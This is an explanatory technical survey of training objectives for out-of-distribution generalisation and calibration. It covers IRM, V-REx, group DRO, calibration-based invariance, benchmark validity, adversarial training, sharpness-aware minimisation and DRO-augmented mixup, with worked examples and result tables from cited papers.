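Unlike label smoothing and mixup, some objectives use information about where each training example came from, such as the hospital or camera, to stop a model from relying on patterns that may not hold elsewhere. These objectives work well on some datasets built to contain such a pattern. On ordinary collections of domains, they rarely beat well-tuned ERM, partly because pooling the data is often the right approach. The gains are more dependable when someone can label the groups on which ERM fails.

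### Why ERM learns the colour

The standard example is the version of Colored MNIST from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019). A network has to tell low handwritten digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). A random quarter of the labels are flipped, so a digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Each digit is also red or green. Colour is a spurious feature because it matches the label for 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but for only 10% in the test domain.

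ERM pools the two training domains, where colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average. Colour is a better cue than shape there, so a model that minimises the average loss follows colour whenever the two disagree. Arjovsky and colleagues' ERM network was 87.4% accurate on the training domains and 17.1% accurate on the test domain. A network given only grey images was 73.0% accurate on the test domain, close to the 75% achievable from shape alone.

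These percentages also determine how confident an ideal ERM model would be, and how often it would be right:

| | Confidence | Right in 80% domain | Right in 90% domain | Right in test domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape agree | 0.94 | 92% | 96% | 25% |
| Colour and shape disagree | 0.65 | 57% | 75% | 4% |

This model is perfectly calibrated on the pooled training data, so temperature scaling fitted to those data would leave it unchanged. Its ECE is 64% in the test domain, but the only sign of this problem in the training data is an ECE of about 4% in each domain taken separately.

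### Penalising differences between domains

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features of the input for which the same final classifier is the best possible in every training domain. Shape meets this condition but colour does not, because the best classifier would give colour more weight in the 90% domain than in the 80% domain.

Enforcing this condition exactly would mean solving a separate optimisation problem for every domain while the features are still changing. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a penalty instead, in a version called IRMv1:

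$$\min_f \sum_e \left[ R_e(f) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial R_e(w \cdot f)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

Here f gives the logits, R_e is the average loss in domain e, and w is a single number that multiplies all the logits. If the derivative is zero, rescaling the logits would not lower the loss in that domain. Multiplying the logits by w is the same as temperature scaling with T = 1/w, so with cross-entropy, the penalty is zero exactly when the temperature fitted separately on each domain is 1.

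For the ideal ERM model above, the derivative is about +0.058 in the 80% domain, where the model is overconfident, and −0.058 in the 90% domain, where it is underconfident. Its cross-entropy is 0.42 in the first domain and 0.29 in the second. A model that uses only shape has a cross-entropy of 0.56 in both and no penalty, so its total loss is lower only if λ is above about 60. The published experiment used a λ of about 91,000. *Fishr* (2021) reports that this value was chosen by a random search over 50 trials.

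Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, propose a simpler penalty, V-REx, on the variance of the losses across the m training domains:

$$\min_f \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(f) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\{R_1(f),\dots,R_m(f)\}$$

With β = 0 this is ERM with equally weighted domains. A large β makes the losses equal, even if that means raising the loss in the easier domain. In the example, a large β leads to the shape model, whose loss is 0.56 in both domains, instead of the ERM model, whose losses are 0.42 and 0.29.

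| Accuracy on Colored MNIST (%) | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| Lowest loss in the worst training domain | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned on the test domain for some of these results. They also ran V-REx on four DomainBed datasets with settings chosen on the training domains, and its accuracy on each was within one percentage point of ERM's.

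IRM and V-REx fail in different situations. Krueger and colleagues made versions of Colored MNIST where the mix of digits or shades also differed between training domains, and V-REx beat IRM on all of them. But both were fragile. In the hardest versions, none of 340 random settings got IRM above chance, and 2% to 24% did for V-REx. IRM does better when some domains are inherently noisier than others. V-REx doesn't distinguish noise from poor learning, so it may make predictions worse in the clean domains to match the noisy ones. Xie, Ye and colleagues argue in *Risk Variance Penalization* (2020) that V-REx lacked a theoretical justification, and they offer a slightly different penalty that has one.

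### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss:

$$\min_f \max_{g} R_g(f)$$

Switching abruptly from one group to another would make training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it measures the group's loss, updates the weight, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1:

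$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta R_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h\,e^{\eta R_h}}$$

The algorithm then updates the network's parameters to lower the weighted loss Σ q_g R_g, where q_g is the weight of group g and R_g is its loss. Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of η = 0.1, one update changes the weights to 0.475 and 0.525. If the second group's loss stays higher, its weight keeps growing.

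The choice of groups matters more than the algorithm. In the table above, the groups were the two training domains, and the model trained on the worst case still learned to use colour because colour is useful in both. A model that uses colour can reduce the worst domain's loss to about 0.42, compared with 0.56 for one that uses shape alone. If the groups were defined by label and colour together, some would consist of digits whose colour is misleading, and a model that relies on colour does badly on those.

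In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) define groups in this second way. Their Waterbirds dataset consists of photos of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, usually the one that matches the bird's habitat. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the rare group is blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signal a contradiction. The table shows test accuracy on the worst group, in percent.

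| | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong weight penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| Waterbirds, early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong weight penalty | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| CelebA, early stopping | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, ordinary training | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, early stopping | 66.0 | 77.7 |

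With ordinary training, a large network fits almost every training example. The training loss is then close to zero in every group, which leaves group DRO little to improve, even though the network still fails on new examples from the rare groups. A strong penalty on large weights, or early stopping, prevents the network from memorising the rare examples. Reducing the loss on one group then increases it on another, and group DRO gives priority to the group with the highest loss.

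Both forms of regularisation hurt ERM on the two image datasets, so comparing the methods under the same regularisation exaggerates the gain. With each method at its best setting, group DRO still led by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI. With early stopping, group DRO lost between one and three points of average accuracy.

Rare groups also tend to have a larger gap between training and test accuracy. With the strong weight penalty, this gap was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore tried adding C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a hyperparameter, so that training puts even more weight on small groups.

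### Calibration on every domain

The coloured digits suggest another approach, since the ERM model was calibrated on the pooled data but not within each domain. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, turn this observation into a general result. They call a two-class classifier invariant if, among inputs that get the same predicted probability α, the share of positives is the same in every training domain:

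$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, e] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)=\alpha,\, e'] \quad \text{for all } \alpha, e, e'$$

In other words, once the model's output is known, the domain gives no further information about the label. A classifier calibrated on every training domain must be invariant, because both sides then equal α. An invariant classifier may be miscalibrated, but the miscalibration at each output is the same on every training domain, so a single remapping of its outputs calibrates it on all of them without increasing its squared error on any.

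This result covers only the training domains. To extend it to new ones, Wald and colleagues assume that the domain has no direct effect on the label and that there are no hidden variables. They prove that a linear classifier on normally distributed features gives every spurious feature zero weight if it is calibrated on enough domains. With two classes, this takes more than twice as many domains as spurious features. The proof also assumes unlimited data from each domain, and Wald and colleagues present the proof as motivation for their methods, not a full justification.

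Since a constant prediction can also be calibrated, accuracy needs separate attention. Wald and colleagues propose three ways to use the idea:

- Among models whose validation accuracy exceeds a chosen threshold, keep the one with the lowest average ECE over the training domains.
- After training, fit an isotonic regression that minimises the squared error in the worst domain, in place of the usual fit to pooled data.
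- Add a calibration penalty for each domain to the training loss, a method they call CLOvE.

For the m examples from one domain, the CLOvE penalty is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}(c_i-p_i)(c_j-p_j)\,k(p_i,p_j)$$

where p_i is the confidence of prediction i, c_i is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, and k is larger the closer the two confidences are. As with rankECE, the products are positive on average where the model is consistently overconfident or underconfident.

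The selection rule was tested on 300 networks trained on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ERM, IRM and CLOvE. Average ECE on held-out data from the training domains correlated at −0.92 with accuracy on the test domain, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. This result is promising for model selection, but it comes from a dataset with one strong spurious feature.

They also used datasets from WILDS, a collection of real distribution shifts. The table shows accuracy in percent for models first trained with ERM, averaged over four runs.

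| | No calibration | Isotonic, pooled | Isotonic, worst domain | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land use from satellite images, worst unseen region | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Tumour tissue, unseen hospital | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Toxic comments, average over demographic groups | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

The satellite result is the most convincing because CLOvE gained more than 11 points, while the standard deviation between runs was below 2 for both models. On the tissue slides, the original model's standard deviation was 14 points, so the nine-point gain is uncertain. On the toxic comments, ordinary isotonic regression on the pooled data gave 13 of the 17 points, so most of that gain did not require calibration by domain. Isotonic regression can change accuracy on a two-class task by moving predictions across the 0.5 threshold. CLOvE also fine-tuned the top layers of a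 trained model, and there was no matching run with plain cross-entropy, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the extra training.

### Do the invariance methods achieve invariance?

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) used the same link to test IRMv1 and four successors. IB-IRM adds a penalty on the variance of the features, BIRM estimates the classifier with Bayesian methods, IRM Game trains one classifier per domain and averages them, and PAIR balances the ordinary loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty as separate goals.

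If a model is equally overconfident everywhere, its ECE should hardly differ between domains. Yoshida and Naganuma therefore measured the variance of ECE across the training and test domains. They stopped training early so that all methods had similar accuracy on the test domain.

| | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-IRM | BIRM | IRM Game | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-domain accuracy (%), average | 77.4 | 78.1 | 76.8 | 75.0 | 76.7 | 75.5 |
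| ECE variance, rotated digits | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 11.2 |
| ECE variance, PACS | 19.9 | 23.6 | 22.1 | 45.8 | 16.7 | 6.2 |
| ECE variance, VLCS | 18.0 | 66.0 | 5.8 | 12.8 | 6.5 | 33.5 |
| ECE variance, average | 13.4 | 31.1 | 9.4 | 20.2 | 9.2 | 17.0 |

IRMv1 is meant to produce consistency across domains, but it was less consistent than ERM on all three datasets. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that IB-IRM comes closest to the original goal. IRM Game had a marginally lower average ECE variance, but IB-IRM had the lowest average on two related measures. No method was best on all three datasets. With three runs each, many differences are small compared with the noise. For example, ERM's variance on PACS was 19.9 with a standard deviation of 17.4.

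Equal ECEs don't guarantee invariance either, because ECE ignores the direction of the error. The ideal ERM model on the coloured digits has the same ECE in both training domains, but it is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other. ECE would show the problem only in the test domain. For their measure, Yoshida and Naganuma assume that models are overconfident in every domain.

IRMv1, IB-IRM, BIRM and PAIR were better calibrated than ERM on the Colored MNIST test domain, and a larger penalty weight λ improved IRMv1's calibration further. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that IB-IRM helps by keeping the network from overfitting hard labels. Label smoothing works the same way, so it would be worth checking how much of the benefit remains after temperature scaling.

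### Objections to invariance training, and replies

The guarantees require many domains. For linear models with d input features, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM finds the invariant solution given at least d − r + d/r sufficiently different domains, where r is the rank of the learned representation (the number of independent directions it keeps). With d = 100 and r = 10, that is 100 domains, whereas PACS has three for training. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the theorem is pessimistic, since two domains were enough for the coloured digits. They may be right, but nobody can tell in advance which real problems also need so few.

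They could not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear features and left it to later work. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) proposes iCaRL, a method whose accuracy on coloured digits and coloured pictures of clothes came close to that of ERM on grey images. This answers the objection for artificial colours, where the spurious feature is simple and known.

The practical penalty, IRMv1, can also fail to select an invariant model. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces the coloured digits to two binary features, shape and colour, and proves that a model which still uses colour can have zero IRMv1 penalty and a lower loss than the best invariant model. The link to temperature scaling explains how. A temperature of 1 can be the best choice in a domain even if the model is overconfident on some inputs and underconfident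 on others, because the errors offset each other. Calibration at every level of confidence rules this out, and Wald and colleagues show that their penalty recovers the best invariant model in this example.

IRM can also fail on other coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran Arjovsky and colleagues' code on a dataset with two colours per label, split into domains in two ways. IRM did no better than ERM with either split, while a network trained on grey images performed well.

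Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue for returning to ERM with stronger regularisation. They assume that the training domains are a random sample from some larger population of domains, and they bound the expected error on a new one. The bound contains a term that shrinks only with the number of domains n, however many images each domain has:

$$3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

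A model can therefore overfit to its domains as well as to its images. Li and colleagues conclude that a model meant for new domains should be simpler than one meant for familiar domains, and that its regularisation should be chosen by holding out whole domains. With only a few domains, the bound is too loose to be useful in practice. At 90% confidence (δ = 0.05) and n = 3, this term alone is 2.4, while the loss cannot exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only with 17 or more domains.

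### When pooling is already optimal

Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, explain why ERM is so hard to beat on the usual benchmarks. A dog has the same label in a photograph, a painting and a sketch, so a single classifier can be the best possible one in every domain. When one is, a flexible enough model trained on the pooled data can approach that optimum. Arjovsky and colleagues (2019) had similarly argued that when people label images by looking at them, the relation between image and label tends to be stable, which gives ERM a good chance of success.

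Under posterior drift, by contrast, the right answer for the same input depends on the domain. Two annotators may disagree about whether a sentence is positive, for example. Zhu and colleagues compare the lowest possible error of a classifier that sees only the input with that of a classifier that also sees metadata M, such as the annotator's age. They prove that

$$R^*_{\text{pool}} - R^*_{\text{informed}} \ge \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{2}$$

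Here γ is the smallest margin between the informed classifier's top two classes, and ε is the probability that two random values of M produce different answers for the same input. If γ is 0.4 and ε is 0.3, metadata lowers the error by at least six percentage points.

Their experiments follow this pattern, with ERM given the metadata as an additional input:

| Test accuracy (%) | Pooled ERM | ERM with metadata |
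|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, with annotator's profile | 49.1 | 90.5 |
| Product ratings, with 20 other reviews by the same person | 72.2 | 73.4 |
| PACS, small DINOv2 network, with image style | 87.6 | 89.0 |
| PACS, large DINOv2 network, with image style | 96.1 | 96.3 |

IRM, group DRO and CORAL, which use the domains only during training, scored between 48% and 49% on the sentiment task, no better than pooled ERM. The jump to 90.5% is surprisingly large for metadata such as age and home region, and needs independent confirmation. On PACS, metadata helped the small network more than the large one. This fits the theory, since a less flexible model can benefit from metadata that a more flexible one doesn't need.

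The coloured digits are also a case of posterior drift. Invariance limits accuracy in the test domain to 75%, while a classifier designed for the reversed colours there could reach 90%. Invariance is the safer choice when there is no information about a new domain, but it discards features that would be useful if such information were available.

### Benchmarks for spurious features disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) found that the best method on one dataset can be among the worst on another. In earlier published results, the best method on Waterbirds was DFR, which keeps a trained network's features and retrains only its last layer on data balanced across groups. DFR came second to last on NICO++, a set of photos of objects in different contexts.

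To find out why, they trained one model with ERM and one with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compared the probabilities that the two models gave to the correct labels in the worst test group:

$$K = \ln \frac{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{reweighted model})}{P(\text{labels of worst group} \mid \text{ERM model})}$$

A high K means that the spurious feature accounts for much of the task's difficulty. K was 2.39 for CelebA and 1.32 for Waterbirds, but −0.47 for NICO++, so NICO++ seems difficult for other reasons.

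Bell and colleagues set three criteria for a benchmark: ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others, different methods should get different scores, and benchmarks with a similar K should rank methods similarly. ImageNetBG, which tests the influence of image backgrounds, failed all three. MultiNLI failed the third and had a K of −0.15, so group DRO's 12-point gain there is weaker evidence about spurious features than its gains on Waterbirds and CelebA.

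Simple rebalancing was among the most dependable of the 22 methods compared. Resampling draws equally from every group, and reweighting gives examples from small groups more weight. Both had high worst-group accuracy that varied little between datasets, as did group DRO and CRT, another rebalancing method. Resampling had the best average over the valid benchmarks and beat group DRO on six of nine datasets, sometimes by very little. It scored 71.0% against group DRO's 70.8% on coloured digits, but 80.0% against 75.9% on photos of cats and dogs indoors and outdoors.

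For a new problem, Bell and colleagues recommend computing K and using the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. This rule matched or beat the two alternatives based on averages for five of the eight datasets, but for the cats and dogs dataset it chose a method that scored 72.3%, while resampling scored 80.0%. Resampling is therefore a sensible baseline for any more complicated objective. It needs group labels for the training data, and Bell and colleagues also used group labels to select models by worst-group validation accuracy. Because resampling changes how common each group is during training, the model's probabilities will usually need recalibrating on data with the real proportions.

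## Training against perturbed inputs and perturbed weights

Unlike group DRO and the invariance penalties, some objectives need no domain or group labels. They shift each image or the network's weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, and train the network to perform well despite the change. Perturbing images protects against deliberate attacks, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images and doesn't reliably help with natural shifts. Perturbing weights has worked better, and part of its calibration gain remains after temperature scaling.

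### One update of each method

Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst nearby version of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, δ for the change to the image, and ε for the most that any pixel may change, often 8/255 of the brightness range. Finding the exact worst case is infeasible for a large network, so it is usually approximated with projected gradient descent (PGD). *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes PGD as changing the image step by step to raise the loss while keeping it within the allowed distance of the original. An ordinary training step on the altered image then updates the weights.

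TRADES keeps the loss on the original image and adds a penalty if the prediction changes under attack:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A larger λ increases stability but reduces clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images). In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, Robey (2024) varied a trade-off parameter of this kind for two ResNets on CIFAR-10, and in both networks clean accuracy fell as accuracy under attack rose.

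Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) leaves the images alone and perturbs the weights:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|v\|_2\le\rho} L(\theta+v)$$

At each update, SAM first moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. This requires two gradient computations instead of one, so training takes about twice as much compute.

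The difference is visible in a small two-class model where the true class's logit exceeds the other by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights are (1, 2), the input is (1, 0.5), the learning rate is 1, and ε and ρ are both 0.2.

| Method | What it perturbs | Probability of the true class | New weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Nothing | 0.881 | (1.119, 2.060) |
| Adversarial training | Input, to (0.8, 0.3) | 0.802 | (1.158, 2.059) |
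| TRADES, λ = 6 | Input, to (0.8, 0.3), and compares it with the original | 0.881 and 0.802 | (1.119, 2.012) |
| SAM | Weights, to (0.821, 1.911) | 0.855 | (1.145, 2.072) |

The attack removes 20% of the first input and 40% of the second. Adversarial training therefore raises the first weight more than ERM does, while TRADES limits the growth of the second. With only one example, SAM just takes a longer step than ERM. In a real network, the gradient at the perturbed weights usually also points in a different direction.

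### Adversarial robustness and natural shifts

*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compares 11 adversarially trained ImageNet models with standard versions of the same networks. It reports robustness as the share of clean accuracy that a model keeps.

| Average over 11 models | Standard | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Share kept under attack | 0.12 | 0.52 |
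| Share kept on distorted images | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Share kept on sketches, silhouettes and other styles | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Calibration error | 0.0056 | 0.0068 |

Hesse and colleagues' conclusion that adversarial training improves robustness to new styles seems too generous. The difference was not significant even at the 20% level, and the measure does not show the loss of clean accuracy. Multiplying the averages gives a rough accuracy on new styles of 49% for the standard models and 47% for the adversarially trained ones, and on distorted images of 54% and 46%. Taori and colleagues found the same pattern on video frames, with positive effective robustness but lower accuracy.

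The networks did rely more on shape, which might help on sketches. When an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the share of decisions that followed shape rose from 29% to 72%.

The calibration result contradicts a 2022 finding by Grabinski and others that adversarially trained ResNets were better calibrated. In the newer comparison, their calibration error was higher, though the difference was significant only at the 20% level. This error combines ECE with a second measure, so its size isn't comparable with ECEs reported elsewhere. Across all 326 models in the study, there was no significant correlation between adversarial robustness and calibration. There was little reason to expect a dependable benefit, since adversarial training minimises a worst-case loss and, as *Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, does not explicitly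 enforce calibration under perturbation.

An attack limited to 8/255 per pixel also differs greatly from a new camera or a drawing style, which can change every pixel by far more. Worse, adversarial training can make a model rely more on shortcuts that fail under shift. In *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) analysed a linear classifier on data with a core feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that usually does. They trained it on clean data, used its gradients to perturb the data, and trained a second classifier on the result. They tested the second classifier on data where the spurious feature carried no information.

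With large perturbations, the second classifier relied more on whichever feature separated the classes more easily. This may be because, as in the tiny model above, the same change removes a smaller share of the larger input. If the larger input measures the background and the smaller one measures the bird, adversarial training shifts the classifier towards the background.

Earlier work had treated this as a general trade-off, with some conditions for attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately. Wang and colleagues found exceptions for attacks of that kind. Training against them reduced reliance on the spurious feature when its correlation with the label was moderate, and even when it was very strong if the core feature was easier to learn. Ordinary adversarial training behaved similarly in their experiments, but these used synthetic data, and with real photos nobody knows beforehand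 which feature is easier to learn. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a practical exception, a gain on recordings of birds.

Calibrating a network after training by temperature scaling does not make it more robust to attack. Suppose that changing an input by a distance d can never move the logits by more than L·d. If the top logit leads the next one by m, the prediction is safe against any change smaller than m/(√2·L). Dividing the logits by a temperature divides both m and L by that temperature, so the safe distance stays the same. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) therefore adjusts the limit L during training. After each epoch, it fits a temperature T on held-out data and sets the new limit to L/T. This tightens the limit if the network is overconfident and loosens it if the network is underconfident,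 until T settles at 1. The trained network has guaranteed safe distances and needs no temperature scaling, though a tight limit still reduces accuracy.

### What perturbing the weights does

The evidence for SAM is more encouraging. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (Tan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three networks trained on ImageNet with and without SAM. The last two columns average the results for motion blur, defocus blur and impulse noise. All figures are percentages, and each cell shows ordinary training first, then SAM.

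| | Clean accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Accuracy on distorted images | ECE on distorted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0 → 77.3 | 3.4 → 1.5 | 1.8 → 1.5 | 32.6 → 33.9 | 9.8 → 5.2 |
| ViT-S/32 | 65.0 → 69.2 | 9.1 → 3.0 | 2.6 → 1.2 | 31.0 → 35.8 | 15.5 → 5.8 |
| ViT-S/16 | 71.4 → 75.4 | 9.7 → 1.8 | 3.7 → 1.7 | 32.4 → 37.1 | 15.0 → 3.8 |

SAM was more accurate in every case. For the two vision transformers, it kept a clear calibration advantage after temperature scaling, which label smoothing and mixup mostly fail to do. For the ResNet, the advantage after scaling was small. The ECEs on distorted images were measured without scaling, so temperature scaling may achieve part of that gain with less computation. SAM was also trained for as many epochs as the ordinary models, so it used about twice the computation.

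In a smaller test, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 got better at rejecting photos of house numbers, with the AUROC rising from 0.84 to 0.86.

Tan and colleagues explain the calibration benefit with an inequality. If p is the probability of the true class at the original weights and p̃ the lower probability at the perturbed ones, then

$$\tilde{\ell}\ \ge\ \ell-\frac{1-\tilde p}{1-p}\,H(p)+H(\tilde p)$$

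where ℓ and ℓ̃ are the two losses and H is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The fraction is greater than 1, so lowering ℓ̃ puts more emphasis on keeping H(p) high, much as focal loss does. The inequality doesn't prove that SAM lowers confidence, however. In the tiny model, SAM's update raised the probability of the true class slightly more than ERM's did.

They also propose a variant, CSAM, which reduces the weight of examples that the perturbed network still classifies confidently. With CSAM, the ResNet-50's ECE after temperature scaling fell further, to 1.1%, and its accuracy rose to 78.0%.

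For larger shifts, the evidence is weaker than the headline figures suggest. *Towards Understanding the Role of Sharpness-Aware Minimization Algorithms for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Schapiro and Zhao, 2024) reports that SAM beat Adam, a standard optimiser, by an average of 4.76% over four shifted datasets. This relative gain equals 3.4 percentage points, and most of it comes from digits with shifted pixel values, where accuracy rose from 85.0% with Adam to 93.9% with SAM. On digits rotated by 60 degrees, accuracy rose only from 25.3% to 26.1%.

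SAM also used a learning rate ten times higher than Adam's, so the objective was not the only difference between them. A larger gain of 8.01% comes from picking the best of eight SAM variants on each shifted test set, which is a form of oracle selection.

### Margins, flat solutions and calibration

Flatness is a poor guide to calibration, although SAM was designed to find flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) compares networks trained from matched random seeds with and without weight decay, augmentation and SAM. The regularised networks often ended in sharper solutions, yet were more accurate, better calibrated and more robust to distortions. SAM itself often increased sharpness by the paper's measures.

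In April 2026, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, proposed margins as the link. An example's margin is the logit of its true class minus the highest other logit. For the lesion photo with logits 2, 1 and 0, the margin is 1 if the lesion is a melanoma and −2 if it is a carcinoma. The robust margin m_ε is the lowest margin that an attack of size ε can produce. With K classes,

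$$\text{ECE}\ \le\ (K-1)\,\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-m_\varepsilon(x,y)}\big]$$

The bound holds because ECE can't exceed the average distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a right answer, this distance is the total probability of the other K − 1 classes, each of which has at most e^(−m) times the probability of the true class. For a wrong answer, the distance is at most 1, and e^(−m) is at least 1 because the margin m is zero or negative. Replacing the ordinary margin with the robust one can't make the right-hand side smaller.

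On test data the bound is very loose. Each mistake adds at least K − 1 to the sum being averaged, so with ten classes the bound exceeds 1, the highest possible ECE, once the error rate passes about 11%. Morosini and colleagues don't claim it is tight. The bound is more useful as a reason to care about examples with low or negative margins than as a way to predict ECE.

Calibration error and sharpness are more closely linked on training data. Once a K-class network classifies every training example correctly, its training ECE is at least 1/K times and at most K − 1 times the average of e^(−margin). The same average puts an upper bound on a standard measure of sharpness, as long as the logits aren't too sensitive to changes in the weights. Calibration error and sharpness on the training set therefore shrink together, but this doesn't guarantee good calibration on test images.

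Experiments with a small network on CIFAR-10 support that distinction. SAM kept sharpness lower than ordinary gradient descent did, but its training ECE peaked at a similar level. Training ECE peaked much lower with Muon, an optimiser that evens out the size of updates in different directions, even though Muon did not find flat solutions. Muon's training ECE then fell to almost zero while its test ECE stayed high. The correlation between sharpness and test ECE during training was 0.97 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), 0.15 with AdamW and −0.10 with Muon.

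#### CalMO

The objective built on this account, CalMO, tries to widen the robust margins directly:

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda_r\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\lambda_s\,\|\nabla_x m(x,y)\|^2$$

The middle term is the TRADES penalty, where x_adv is the attacked image. The last term penalises margins that change quickly with the input, because a wide margin on a training image is of little use if it shrinks sharply for nearby inputs. Morosini and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 10,000 steps with four optimisers, changing only the loss between runs with the same optimiser.

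| Optimiser | Accuracy (%), cross-entropy → CalMO | ECE (%), cross-entropy → CalMO |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2 → 80.1 | 8.1 → 5.6 |
| AdamW | 80.7 → 83.2 | 6.1 → 4.5 |
| Muon | 80.3 → 81.7 | 6.5 → 1.9 |
| SAM | 85.0 → 85.2 | 2.0 → 1.7 |

The gain with Muon is large, and neither penalty produced it alone. With SAM, the difference is smaller than the variation between runs. Plain cross-entropy with SAM was more accurate than CalMO with any other optimiser, and about as well calibrated as the best of them.

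Accuracy rose here, although adversarial training usually lowers it, probably because the penalty was mild (λ_r = 0.5) and the baselines needed more regularisation. The attack was also weak, because three steps of 2/255 from the original image can't reach the stated limit of 8/255. The figures are for ordinary test images without temperature scaling, so it is still unclear whether CalMO helps under distribution shift or outperforms temperature scaling.

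### Combining mixup with a worst-case penalty

Mixup and its relatives can make networks more accurate on distorted images but badly miscalibrated. Hu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Mixup Calibration with Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, try to keep the accuracy and repair the calibration. Where group DRO looks for the worst group, Wasserstein robust optimisation looks for the worst distribution within a distance ρ of the training data. The Wasserstein distance measures how far one would have to move the examples to turn one distribution into the other. Since the worst distribution is hard to find, their method, DRO-Augment, uses an approximation:

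$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\ell_i+\rho\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\|\nabla\ell_i\|_*^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q}$$

The second term penalises a loss that changes quickly as the example changes. Both terms are computed on mixed examples. The augmentations include NoisyMix, which blends the network's internal features, adds noise and trains the network to make stable predictions. The table shows ECE in percent for a ResNet-18.

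| | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, distorted |
|---|---|---|
| No mixing | 3.34 | 17.56 |
| Mixup | 14.03 | 12.44 |
| Mixup + DRO | 7.54 | 7.25 |
| NoisyMix | 20.23 | 20.76 |
| NoisyMix + DRO | 8.49 | 7.77 |

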